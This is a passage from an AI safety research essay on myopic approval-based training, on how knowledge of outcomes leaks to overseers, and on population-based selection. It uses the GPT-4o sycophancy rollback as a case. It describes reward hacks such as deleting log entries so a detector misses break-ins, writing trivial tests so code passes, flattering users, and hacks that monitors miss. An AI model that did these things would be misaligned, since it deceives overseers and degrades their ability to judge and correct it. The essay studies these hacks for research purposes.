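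A natural cutoff is the moment before the agent acts again. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending with a reward or with a response from the environment that the agent could take into account. If the overseer sees only that response, no later action by the agent can improve the rating. This also fits Theorem 3.1, under which the agent already has an incentive to control the state its action directly affects.

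However, the frozen-model experiment shows that this cutoff isn't enough. If another model makes the loan decision, it does so before the agent acts again, so the rule would let the overseer see the decision and its score. The slanted summary would then get high approval, as it did in the experiment. The overseer therefore also needs a limit on which kinds of consequences to consider.

Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as legitimate evidence when the decision-maker knew something the judge doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to hide it. This suggests that an overseer could use consequences that reveal what an action was, but not those that only show how well things went. If the action was sending an email, the overseer could use a notice that the address doesn't exist or a reply pointing out that the attachment is missing, but not an enthusiastic thank-you note. Many replies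 contain both kinds of information, so someone would have to separate the two before the overseer sees any of it.

Nobody has established how many steps past an action an overseer can safely see before rating it, and there may be no general answer. If hindsight ratings behave like the optimization horizon in Camera Dropbox, the safe limit depends on the length of the shortest hack, which developers usually don't know in advance. Researchers could test this by letting the overseer see one, two, five or ten steps past each action while keeping training myopic.

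A cutoff also applies only to the action under review. An overseer who can't see the reply to the current email may have read the replies to hundreds of earlier ones.

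## An overseer who learns what has worked before

An overseer who has read the replies to hundreds of emails will probably rate the next one more accurately than a newcomer would. The rating still counts as a foresight rating because it comes before anyone answers. But the overseer's expectations come from what happened after similar emails, so outcome information reaches the approval signal through the overseer's memory. Hiding that email's outcome can prevent outcome bias, but it doesn't remove what the overseer learned from earlier ones. This happens even if developers don't refit an approval model, because learning from experience changes the overseer's ratings in much the same way.

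### Christiano's dilemma

Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, described the problem in an online discussion about how to design rewards. Another participant asked why an overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are hard to discover, and that people probably rely on many such actions when they act intelligently. If the overseer rejects these actions, the agent never learns to use them. A more capable overseer would understand some of them, but by then the agent might be capable of others that are even harder to explain.

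The participant then suggested that the overseer could see that an action had worked and approve it for that reason, perhaps after looking through data from past training. Christiano objected that this brings back the original danger. If the overseer accepts "it worked" as a good enough argument, the agent may know something the overseer doesn't, such as why the action only looked good.

An overseer who expects an action to work because similar actions have worked can approve a hack even without seeing that action's outcome. But if the overseer refuses to reason this way, the agent will be less capable than agents trained by other methods, and developers will be tempted to use those methods instead.

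*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from the research organization Ought, contrasts judging something by how well it works with judging whether it is "structurally the right thing to do". Christiano's point makes this contrast less clear for human judges. An experienced engineer may judge a design sound from its structure alone, but much of that judgment comes from earlier designs that held up or failed.

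### How a measurement error becomes sincere approval

The participant replied with the example of someone who defends a computer network using an imperfect attack detector and tries many protective measures. One measure happens to make the detector miss attacks, so the defender concludes that the measure works and uses it much more often.

To see how this could affect an agent's training, suppose the defender later becomes an overseer. The detector looks for repeated failed logins, which often come before a break-in. One of the measures deletes repeated log entries to save space, so the detector has little left to find. With invented numbers, the defender's experience might be:

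| Measure | Weeks with a break-in | Break-ins the detector catches | Weeks with an alarm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Longer passwords | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Deleting repeated log entries | 50% | 10% | 5% |

The defender sees only the last column, which is the product of the other two. The error then turns into approval in six steps:

1. The detector misses most break-ins after someone deletes the repeated entries.
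2. The error occurs only with this measure, so it doesn't average out when the defender compares measures.
3. The defender concludes that deleting entries prevents break-ins. The same reasoning leads to a correct conclusion about longer passwords.
4. Later, as an overseer, the defender reviews an agent's proposal to delete repeated entries on a different network. The overseer doesn't know what will happen there, but expects few break-ins and gives the proposal a high rating.
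5. Myopic training reinforces the proposal immediately.
6. The agent deletes entries on more networks, their alarms go quiet, and the overseer becomes more confident.

The overseer is sincere throughout and never rates an action after seeing its result, which satisfies the condition that Farquhar and colleagues set for approval. Yet deleting the entries is the first step of a hack that succeeds only when the detector reads the shortened log. An overseer without this experience would have had no particular reason to approve the deletion.

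More experience of the same kind doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose the defender is at first 90 percent sure that deleting entries makes no difference, and sees an 8 percent chance that it prevents break-ins and a 2 percent chance that it blinds the detector. Suppose also that 55 percent of weeks pass without an alarm if deleting entries makes no difference, and 95 percent do if it either prevents break-ins or blinds the detector. After ten weeks without an alarm, a defender who reasons correctly should put the chances at about 4 percent for no difference, 77 percent for prevention and 19 percent for blinding. Prevention remains four times as likely as blinding however long the alarms stay quiet, because a quiet week is equally likely under both explanations.

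### When a learning process is riggable

We can determine formally whether an agent's actions can steer what the overseer learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximize it. Its definitions also apply to an overseer who learns which actions to approve, if the overseer's approval takes the place of the learned reward.

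Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let μ be an environment, which determines what the agent observes after each action. The prior ξ gives the probability of each possible environment before the agent acts. A learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) of arriving at reward function R after history h. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η, which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

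$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

In other words, the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the history matters only as evidence about those facts.

A weaker condition concerns the average reward function that the process will arrive at if the agent follows policy π:

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R.$$

The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push the learning in a particular direction. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

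Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. Success is easier for a banker, who gets a reward of 10, than for a doctor, who gets 1. The result of the test depends on how the parents would answer:

| How the parents would answer | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree, and both careers are equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact. |
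| Each is equally likely to name either career, whatever the other would say | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of each career is one half whichever parent the child asks, but if they disagree, the choice of parent decides. |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Riggable | The child chooses a career by choosing a parent. |

The researchers also trained agents on a gridworld version in which each move reduced the reward by 0.1. When the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the agent could have gone straight to the banker reward for a total of 9.9. Instead, it first went to the mother, whose answer made that reward count in full, and ended up with 9.5. When both parents would say doctor, the agent asked neither, so its goal remained an even mix of the two careers. It then took the banker reward, which gave it a total of 4.9 under that mixed goal but −0.1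 under the answer both parents would have given.

### Applying the test to overseers

One kind of overseer learns from the agent's own results and takes a quiet detector as a sign of safety. Suppose deleting log entries blinds the detector. If the agent deletes entries, the detector stays quiet and the overseer learns to approve of deletion. If the agent requires longer passwords instead, the overseer learns to approve of longer passwords and gets no evidence in favor of deletion. The facts are the same in both cases, but what the overseer learns depends on what the agent did, so the process is riggable.

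Suppose the overseer learns from the reports of investigators who examine computers at other companies and find out how intruders got in. The agent can't change these reports, so the overseer's conclusions are the same on average whatever the agent does. If the overseer uses the reports only as evidence about which measures work, the process is uninfluenceable. It may still be inaccurate. If the investigators also rely on shortened logs, they will make the same mistake as the detector, even though the agent didn't influence them.

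An overseer can learn from an agent's results without being so easy to mislead. The defender who allowed for a 19 percent chance that the detector was blinded treated the quiet weeks only as evidence. The process is uninfluenceable under that defender's prior. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows the relevant probabilities, and an agent may know more than its overseer. An agent that knew deletion blinded the detector could raise the defender's belief in prevention from 8 to 77 percent just by deleting entries for ten weeks, so the process is riggable under the agent's prior. This is a mathematical version of Christiano's worry about an agent that knows something its overseer doesn't.

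Whether learning is safe also depends on who or what labels the results. An overseer who studies an agent's past work with help from reliable investigators would be in a similar position to Heath's classifiers, whose labels the agent couldn't change by blocking the camera.

The agents in the parent experiment were maximizing the reward they would eventually learn, so they had an incentive to rig the process. A myopically trained agent has no such incentive, but it can still distort the process, as with refitted approval models. If it deletes some entries while exploring, or to save space, the overseer will draw the same conclusion as if the agent had deleted them to influence that conclusion.

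Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certain to be riggable. An overseer who keeps learning on the job fits this description. They propose basing the reward on what would have happened without the agent's influence. In their example, an agent told to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour could write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what the person would have written if the agent had never been turned on, the agent gains nothing by changing the envelope.

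For an overseer, the equivalent would be the approval they would have given if they had never seen this agent's results. Developers could estimate it by withholding those results from some overseers. This is easier with AI overseers, because developers can keep an old copy, but the copy will lack anything people have learned since it was saved.

### Whether understanding filters out accidents

Christiano replied to worries about ordinary human error by arguing that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work. He made exceptions for people who find a good-looking action by luck or run a very powerful search. Farquhar and colleagues rely on a similar filter when they ask overseers to approve only actions whose usefulness the overseers can see for themselves.

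In the network example, this filter might work. Longer passwords keep intruders out because they are harder to guess. Deleting repeated log entries has no obvious effect on an intruder, so an overseer who insists on a reason would withhold approval despite the quiet weeks. The overseer could also stage a harmless attack and check whether the detector notices it. Quiet weeks alone can't show whether a change prevented intrusions or stopped the detector from noticing them, but this test can.

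However, training an agent makes Christiano's exceptions much more common. If each new measure has a 2 percent chance of fooling the detector, someone who tries 20 measures has a 33 percent chance of finding at least one that does, while an agent that tries 200 has a 98 percent chance. RL often involves many thousands of attempts. Even if the overseer rejects most of the false successes, the rest will pass because their explanations are plausible. For instance, the agent might say that shorter logs let the detector finish its scan before an intruder can do damage. Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to find explanations that the overseer likes.

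The participant in the discussion also objected that if overseers sometimes trust an action because similar ones have worked, they don't always understand why their decisions work, so the filter can't be complete. Christiano doubted there was a clear line between actions people understand and actions they don't. Any real action has some consequences people can foresee and many they can't.

Shah argued in his debate with Ngo that people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. This also creates a problem for the filter, because people often form habits by repeating what seemed to work, and an overseer may no longer remember the cases behind a habit or how anyone measured success in them. Asking for reasons helps with unfamiliar proposals, but a habit can make a bad proposal feel too familiar to question.

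### What overseers lose without results

The other half of Christiano's dilemma is that refusing to learn from results has a downside, which Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks would be very large for advanced systems. He was writing about an earlier version of the proposal, which Shah has since confirmed is the same idea as MONA. Byrnes accepts that the proposal removes one way training could teach an agent to seek power, but doubts the resulting agent could get much done.

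In one of his examples, an AI system is designing an airplane and proposes to email a bolt supplier to ask at what temperature its factory tempers steel. This could be an excellent question, but to see why, an auditor would have to know a lot about the design so far, aerospace engineering, and metallurgy. Because the agent has learned to care only about how its next step will look, the auditor has to be able to pick out this email from a thousand or even a million similar ones that wouldn't advance the project, not just confirm that the question is reasonable.

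Suppose an overseer rates 1,000 similar emails with some random error, and only one of them is useful. If the useful email's average rating would be one standard deviation of the error above the others', a rough calculation gives it the highest rating less than 2 percent of the time. Even with an advantage of three standard deviations, it comes first only about 41 percent of the time.

Byrnes expects such a project to go worse than if the overseer had done the work alone, unless each audit repeats a large part of the project. He thinks actions meant to gather information would suffer especially. Shah points out that overseers can see the history of a task. This is a good answer for booking a restaurant table, but for a year of airplane design, reading the history closely enough to judge one email could take almost as long as doing the work.

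Learning from past results would make the audit much easier. After 50 projects, the overseer might notice that designs need fewer changes when someone asks about the steel early on, and could then approve the email without knowing much about this particular airplane. Byrnes's objection therefore gives developers a strong reason to let overseers learn in the way that worries Christiano.

A forecasting tournament provides some evidence of how much a focus on results can improve judgment. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 people to be accountable for their results, their reasoning process or both. Over ten months, the forecasters could answer 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone received the same training in good forecasting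 practice. The outcome group was scored only on accuracy, and the process group on the quality of its explanations and on habits associated with good forecasting. The hybrid group's score weighted accuracy and process equally.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. A forecaster who gives 75 percent to an event that happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the scores were:

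| Forecasters accountable for | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---:|
| Outcomes | 0.277 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

The outcome group's error was about 16 percent lower than the process group's, and its lead grew over the season. The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6 percent of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2 percent for the outcome group's explanations. But when readers changed their forecasts, the average improvement in accuracy was about the same for both groups' explanations, so the more persuasive explanations were not more informative. An overseer who relies on an agent's explanations could mistake a more persuasive explanation for a more informative one.

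The study is only indirect evidence about overseers. It varied what forecasters were accountable for, but all of them learned how their questions turned out. An overseer who saw no results might do worse than the process group, though Chang and colleagues didn't test this. Learning from outcomes was also safe in the study because the forecasters couldn't influence world events or how the researchers scored them. It is less safe when the outcomes come from an agent that controls its own logs.

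Even the process scores depended partly on past results. Half of each score came from four habits, including how often people updated their forecasts and how many news links they clicked. The researchers had chosen these because the habits had predicted accuracy in the tournament's first three years. Developers who write guidelines for overseers would probably also start with what had worked before. If they learned what worked from agents that could fool the detector, an overseer who followed the guidelines could approve the same hack without ever seeing a result.

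## Population-based training: selection between runs undoes short-sightedness

Developers might keep outcomes away from the overseer, the guidelines and the approval model, yet still use outcomes to decide which training runs to continue. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how this selection affects learners whose training rewards only immediate results. The learners almost always behaved short-sightedly when trained on their own, but often did not when an outer loop repeatedly copied the best performers.

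### Copying the best runs

The outer loop was population-based training (PBT), a method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Several learners train in parallel. Each has its own weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and its own hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each update. After a fixed number of training steps, called the interval, the outer loop in the 2020 experiments does the following:

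1. It evaluates every learner.
2. It replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, including their weights and hyperparameters.
3. It changes the hyperparameters slightly at random.

Training then resumes until the next interval ends. Many other outer loops adjust only hyperparameters, but PBT also copies weights, so a behavior that one learner acquired by chance can spread through the population.

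### Incentives that are present but hidden

Krueger and colleagues begin with a system that recommends news articles and is judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning to predict its users better, or by changing its audience until the remaining users are easy to predict. They call this kind of change auto-induced distributional shift, because the system alters the distribution of its own inputs.

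An incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve measured performance. It is hidden from a learner if the learner would not acquire the behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Otherwise, it is revealed. A learner that is too weak, undertrained or unlucky may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, so good behavior doesn't prove that an incentive is hidden.

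A recommender that learns only from the current click can't learn how today's article affects next month's audience, so the incentive to drive away unpredictable users is present but hidden. An outer loop that compares several recommenders by their accuracy after a month may reveal the incentive, because the recommenders that lost those users will tend to score higher.

In these terms, MONA hides incentives for multi-step reward hacks, but Theorem 3.1 doesn't cover a procedure that compares runs.

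### Two tests of short-sightedness

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests, so that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive its training revealed.

In the prediction test, the learner receives no input and predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂. Both have a mean of 0, so the best prediction at any single step is 0 for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the next y₁ will be exactly 0. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step but removes the variance of y₁, written σ², from the error at the next step. The biased prediction therefore lowers the total expected error in the long run whenever σ² is greater than 0.25.

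The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent with discount factor γ should therefore cooperate only if γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should always defect, even though this earns an average of −0.5 and always cooperating would earn an average of 0. Defecting is the short-sighted behavior the designers want here, while cooperating with one's future self represents the long-term strategy they are trying to exclude.

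The agents learned with REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm. PBT ranked them only by their reward at the last step of each interval. In the prediction test, it used only the error at that step.

### How often the learners failed

Without an outer loop, the learners passed both tests and showed almost no sign of the long-term strategy, but with PBT and a large population they often failed. Krueger and colleagues compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 in the dilemma test and found that cooperation required a large enough population and short intervals between outer-loop steps. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which the outer loop can then copy. Shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy it before myopic training makes every learner defect.

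Cooperation appeared even with an interval of one step. This is surprising because the outer loop then takes no more of the future into account than the learners do. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop still favors cooperation because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, and so is already receiving the benefit.

They illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one, A, switches to defecting. The example leaves out myopic training, and the outer loop replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best after every step. Breaking ties arbitrarily, their rules give:

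| Step | A | B | C, D and E | Replacement after the step |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects: 0.5 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperate: 0 | B becomes a copy of A |
| 2 | Defects: −0.5 | Defects: 0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | A becomes a copy of B |
| 3 | Defects: −0.5 | Defects: −0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | A becomes a copy of C |
| 4 | Cooperates: −1 | Defects: −0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | A becomes a copy of C |
| 5 | Cooperates: 0 | Defects: −0.5 | Cooperate: 0 | B becomes a copy of C |
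| 6 | Cooperates: 0 | Cooperates: −1 | Cooperate: 0 | B becomes a copy of C |

Defection spreads to one neighbor while it benefits from earlier cooperation, then dies out. From step 7 on, everyone cooperates again, even though no one ever added up rewards over several steps.

A control experiment confirmed that optimizing over a longer horizon can also reveal the incentive. Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize the sum of rewards over each interval. This produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

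Another control had no outer loop. Its agent used Q-learning, again with γ = 0, which here meant averaging the rewards that followed each move. Because the agent tended to repeat itself, each move's average came mostly from steps where the agent had just made the same move. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but only under starting conditions the researchers had arranged; otherwise it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behavior if the learner credits its current move with the benefits of earlier ones.

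For approval training, the one-step result matters more than the long-interval one. Developers can't make selection safe just by measuring a metric at a single moment, since that measurement may depend on everything the agent did before.

### A simulated news site

To see whether the same thing happens in a less artificial setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click and puts one at the top. Seeing an article makes that type of user more interested in similar ones. Users also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them.

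The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, with and without PBT, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Every ten steps, PBT replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate. It did not change the hyperparameters, so any effect of PBT came from copying weights.

Accuracy rose faster with PBT than with ordinary training, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site usually had only one type of user left. A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it shows them more interesting articles, so the researchers also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. PBT caused less change than ordinary training below 60 percent accuracy and more change above it.

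The simulation is weaker evidence than the unit tests, because the researchers built in the feedback from recommendations to users, and the result depends on the audience changing faster than people's interests do. It still supports the claim that selecting for accuracy can favor recommenders that change their audience, even if nobody rewards them for doing so.

Developers of real recommenders also train repeatedly and compare results. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that this outer loop could push systems with short-term objectives toward long-term manipulation that increases company profits. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), some practitioners know that repeated retraining on long-term metrics should turn a myopic recommender into the equivalent of an RL agent, just as refitting does in the Camera Dropbox calculation.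 The paper suggests treating the longest horizon among such a system's metrics as the system's own horizon. No one has studied how strongly this affects real users.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. It places N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison.

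With swapping, an agent that cooperates in the dilemma test leaves the benefit to whichever agent arrives next. This raises a rival's score, so PBT is less likely to copy the cooperator. In both tests, swapping reduced long-term behavior to nearly the level without PBT. It also stopped the Q-learning agents from mostly cooperating. It worked less well in small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

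On the simulated news site, swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in users when the researchers combined it with PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. All 20 copies of the site start with the same users but soon develop different audiences, so a recommender that has adapted to one audience makes poor predictions for the next. Krueger and colleagues concluded that swapping was unsuitable for this environment. Swapping needs copies that stay similar enough for the same behavior to be best in all of them.

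In the programming task from the MONA experiments, developers could swap agents by having each one write code for tests that another agent wrote. If the developers ranked agents by how many of those tests their code passed, an agent that wrote trivial tests would help its rival instead of itself. Swapping might work for short, interchangeable tasks, but it would be hard for a year of airplane design, because an agent that took over a half-finished design would need to know why its predecessor had made each choice.

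### Selecting among approval-trained agents

Suppose developers train 20 agents with MONA on the programming task. Thorough and trivial tests get the same approval, so training pushes the agents toward neither, and two of them happen to settle on trivial tests. With the earlier invented numbers, those two agents' code passes all of their own tests, while the other agents' code passes 60 percent of theirs. If the developers repeatedly rank the agents by this pass rate and copy the best four over the worst four, the number writing trivial tests rises from 2 to 4, 8, 12, 16 and, after the fifth selection, 20.

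No update in any of these runs credits an action with a later reward, and no approval score depends on an outcome. The approval model also doesn't change, so developers would learn nothing by comparing successive approval models, although that comparison would expose the damage from refitting in Camera Dropbox. They would instead have to compare the agents they kept with those they discarded. If both groups earned the same approval but the kept agents had much better outcomes, someone would need to find out why.

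Selection faces less opposition from training in this example than in the dilemma test, where myopic training pushed every agent back toward defecting. MONA discourages a hack only if the overseer gives the hack's first step less approval than the alternative, which may not happen when the overseer doesn't recognize the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues think that a myopic agent is highly unlikely to find and exploit a long-term hack without explicit planning, and that an accidental hack is much less dangerous than one that training has searched for. That is reasonable for a single run. But if developers train many agents and keep those with the best outcomes, they may keep one that found a hack by accident, and further selection can then refine the hack.

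Rejecting any agent that a monitor catches cheating would help, but it would also select for hacks the monitor misses. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) makes this point about monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Even if developers never train against the monitor, using its findings to choose training methods favors misbehavior it can't detect.

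### How strong selection would be in practice

PBT may select hundreds of times, while developers often choose just once among a few finished models. The difference matters because choosing among finished models can only pick out what training has already produced, whereas training against a test lets a model find new ways to pass it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a blog post, makes this point by comparing them to two ways of getting a French phrase translated. If you ask passersby, the first to succeed will probably speak French. If you put up a poster offering a million pounds, people who don't speak French will look it up.

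Even one choice can matter, though. Suppose each run has a 5 percent chance of producing a hack, and a hack always gives the best outcome. A developer who picks a run at random gets a hack 5 percent of the time. Picking the best of eight runs raises that to 34 percent, and picking the best of 27 raises it to 75 percent. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) describes choosing which version to release as selection among models, and gives the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 variants on a public chatbot ranking before it released Llama 4.

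These percentages assume that a complete hack has already appeared in some run. A hack that takes many coordinated steps may not appear in any run, and then a single choice between runs can't select it. Repeated selection could assemble it gradually, but only if each part improves the outcome. Gradient descent, which changes a model's weights during training, is usually much more efficient because it calculates which changes would increase the reward instead of relying on chance to produce them. Farquhar and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare training against a weak monitor to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

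It also matters whether developers copy weights. If they keep only the best run's hyperparameters and train a new agent from scratch, that agent has to find the hack again by chance, though the chosen hyperparameters might make this more likely.

### Population-based training on language models

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) adapted PBT to language models, where developers had rarely used it. In the main experiments, eight copies of a small Qwen model trained on automatically checked tasks, including puzzles and simulated office work. The training procedure periodically compared each copy's validation score with the others' and, if a copy was far enough behind, replaced its weights with those of a better copy.

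The table shows the average accuracy on separate test puzzles near the end of training. The researchers started once from carefully tuned hyperparameters and once from poor ones.

| Method | Tuned start | Poor start |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eight independent runs | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Selection without random changes to hyperparameters | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Selection with random changes | 77.6% | 76.4% |

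With a tuned start, copying successful models accounted for the whole improvement. Xu and colleagues tested how much the weights mattered on another set of tasks by combining a population's final hyperparameters into one configuration and using it to train new models from scratch. These models did better than the original independent runs but worse than the population. Developers who discard the weights therefore lose part of the benefit of selection, and presumably part of its side effects too.

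Selection was also frequent, so the objection that real outer loops select only a few times doesn't apply to this method. Models copied other models' weights 82 times in the eight-member puzzle run and 180 times in a run with 16 members.

The experiment doesn't test whether selection reveals hidden incentives, because every model was already learning from final results. But Xu and colleagues found flaws in the puzzles that show what selection might favor. In one family of sliding puzzles, about half the boards were unsolvable, so a model could earn roughly half the available score by always answering that there was no solution. The researchers fixed this before the main experiments. Otherwise, the outer loop would have favored any model that started doing this before it learned to solve the puzzles.

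Nobody appears to have repeated Krueger and colleagues' tests on language models as of December 2026. Researchers could start with the programming task, training eight agents with MONA and periodically replacing the worst with a copy of the best. They would rank the agents by the agents' own tests in one condition and by hidden tests in another. In a third, they would copy agents at random, since copying alone can make a chance behavior common. If trivial tests spread much more often when agents were ranked by their own tests, selection would have revealed an incentive that myopic training had hidden.

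## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: developers adjust rewards and ship by metrics

Population-based training selects between versions of a model automatically, but most developers make that choice themselves and may also change the reward between rounds. OpenAI did both before it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

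### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI published a short account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29, 2025, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2. According to the second, OpenAI trains each update on examples of ideal answers and then with RL. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written rules for model behavior), and whether users like it. Developers often test many small changes separately, then combine them into one model and test that model.

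With the April update, OpenAI wanted to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Among other changes, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals or describes an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so this diagnosis is plausible but unconfirmed.

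A calculation with invented numbers shows how separate tests could miss the problem. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the new signals score them 0.5 and 0.9. Each of three changes moves 15 percent of the total weight from the primary signal to the new ones:

| Changes adopted | Reward for the candid reply | Reward for the flattering reply |
|---|---:|---:|
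| One | 0.755 | 0.645 |
| Two | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| Three | 0.665 | 0.735 |

With any one or two of the changes, the candid reply still earns a higher reward than the flattering one. Flattery earns more only when all the changes are combined, so developers would have to test the combined model for flattery specifically. OpenAI had no such test in its release process.

### Why the update shipped

The offline evaluations, which test a model without live users, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. These impressions were OpenAI's only grounds for holding back the update, and it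 released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

A New York Times investigation describes a sharper conflict. According to a reprint in Khaleej Times, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these versions, users preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The news site The Decoder adds in its summary of the investigation that daily and weekly return rates had become key success metrics, and that the team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic.

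According to OpenAI's own account, hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to favorable results from users than to the doubts of people whose job was to judge the model before release.

### The rollback and the new rules

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

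The version OpenAI restored may also have had the problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when company leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Those emails came before the April update, so the reward signal introduced with it can't explain them.

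OpenAI promised to let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. These changes make release decisions depend somewhat more on judging a model's behavior in advance and less on A/B test results.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned a different remedy, giving heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could help if users eventually tire of flattery. But a metric measured weeks later rewards whatever made people come back, including dependence on the chatbot, and HH had already done well on return visits.

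### How the case bears on approval

OpenAI did not train GPT-4o with MONA, and MONA would not have prevented a single-step hack like flattery. The case is evidence about how developers contribute to outcome leakage, which they would do in the same way if the agent were trained myopically.

A thumbs-up is partly approval and partly outcome. The user often gives it before acting on the answer, so it resembles the immediate ratings in the shopping experiment. For OpenAI's developers, however, it was a result measured after deployment, and they added it to the reward for the next model. Return visits are outcomes in the full sense. The primary reward signal and the expert testers were closer to an overseer's foresight. OpenAI put results ahead of them twice, first when developers reweighted the reward and again when the company chose what to release.

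Developers of a MONA agent would also have to decide how to adjust rewards and which versions to ship. They might give more approval to a reassuring tone because customers stayed longer with versions that had it. Training would still be myopic, but the approval would now reward behavior that had kept customers using earlier versions.

### Training on live user behavior

Meta has measured the effects of giving user reactions more weight in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million chatbot messages to predict which ones would receive a heart from the user. They used this model, along with rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

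| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

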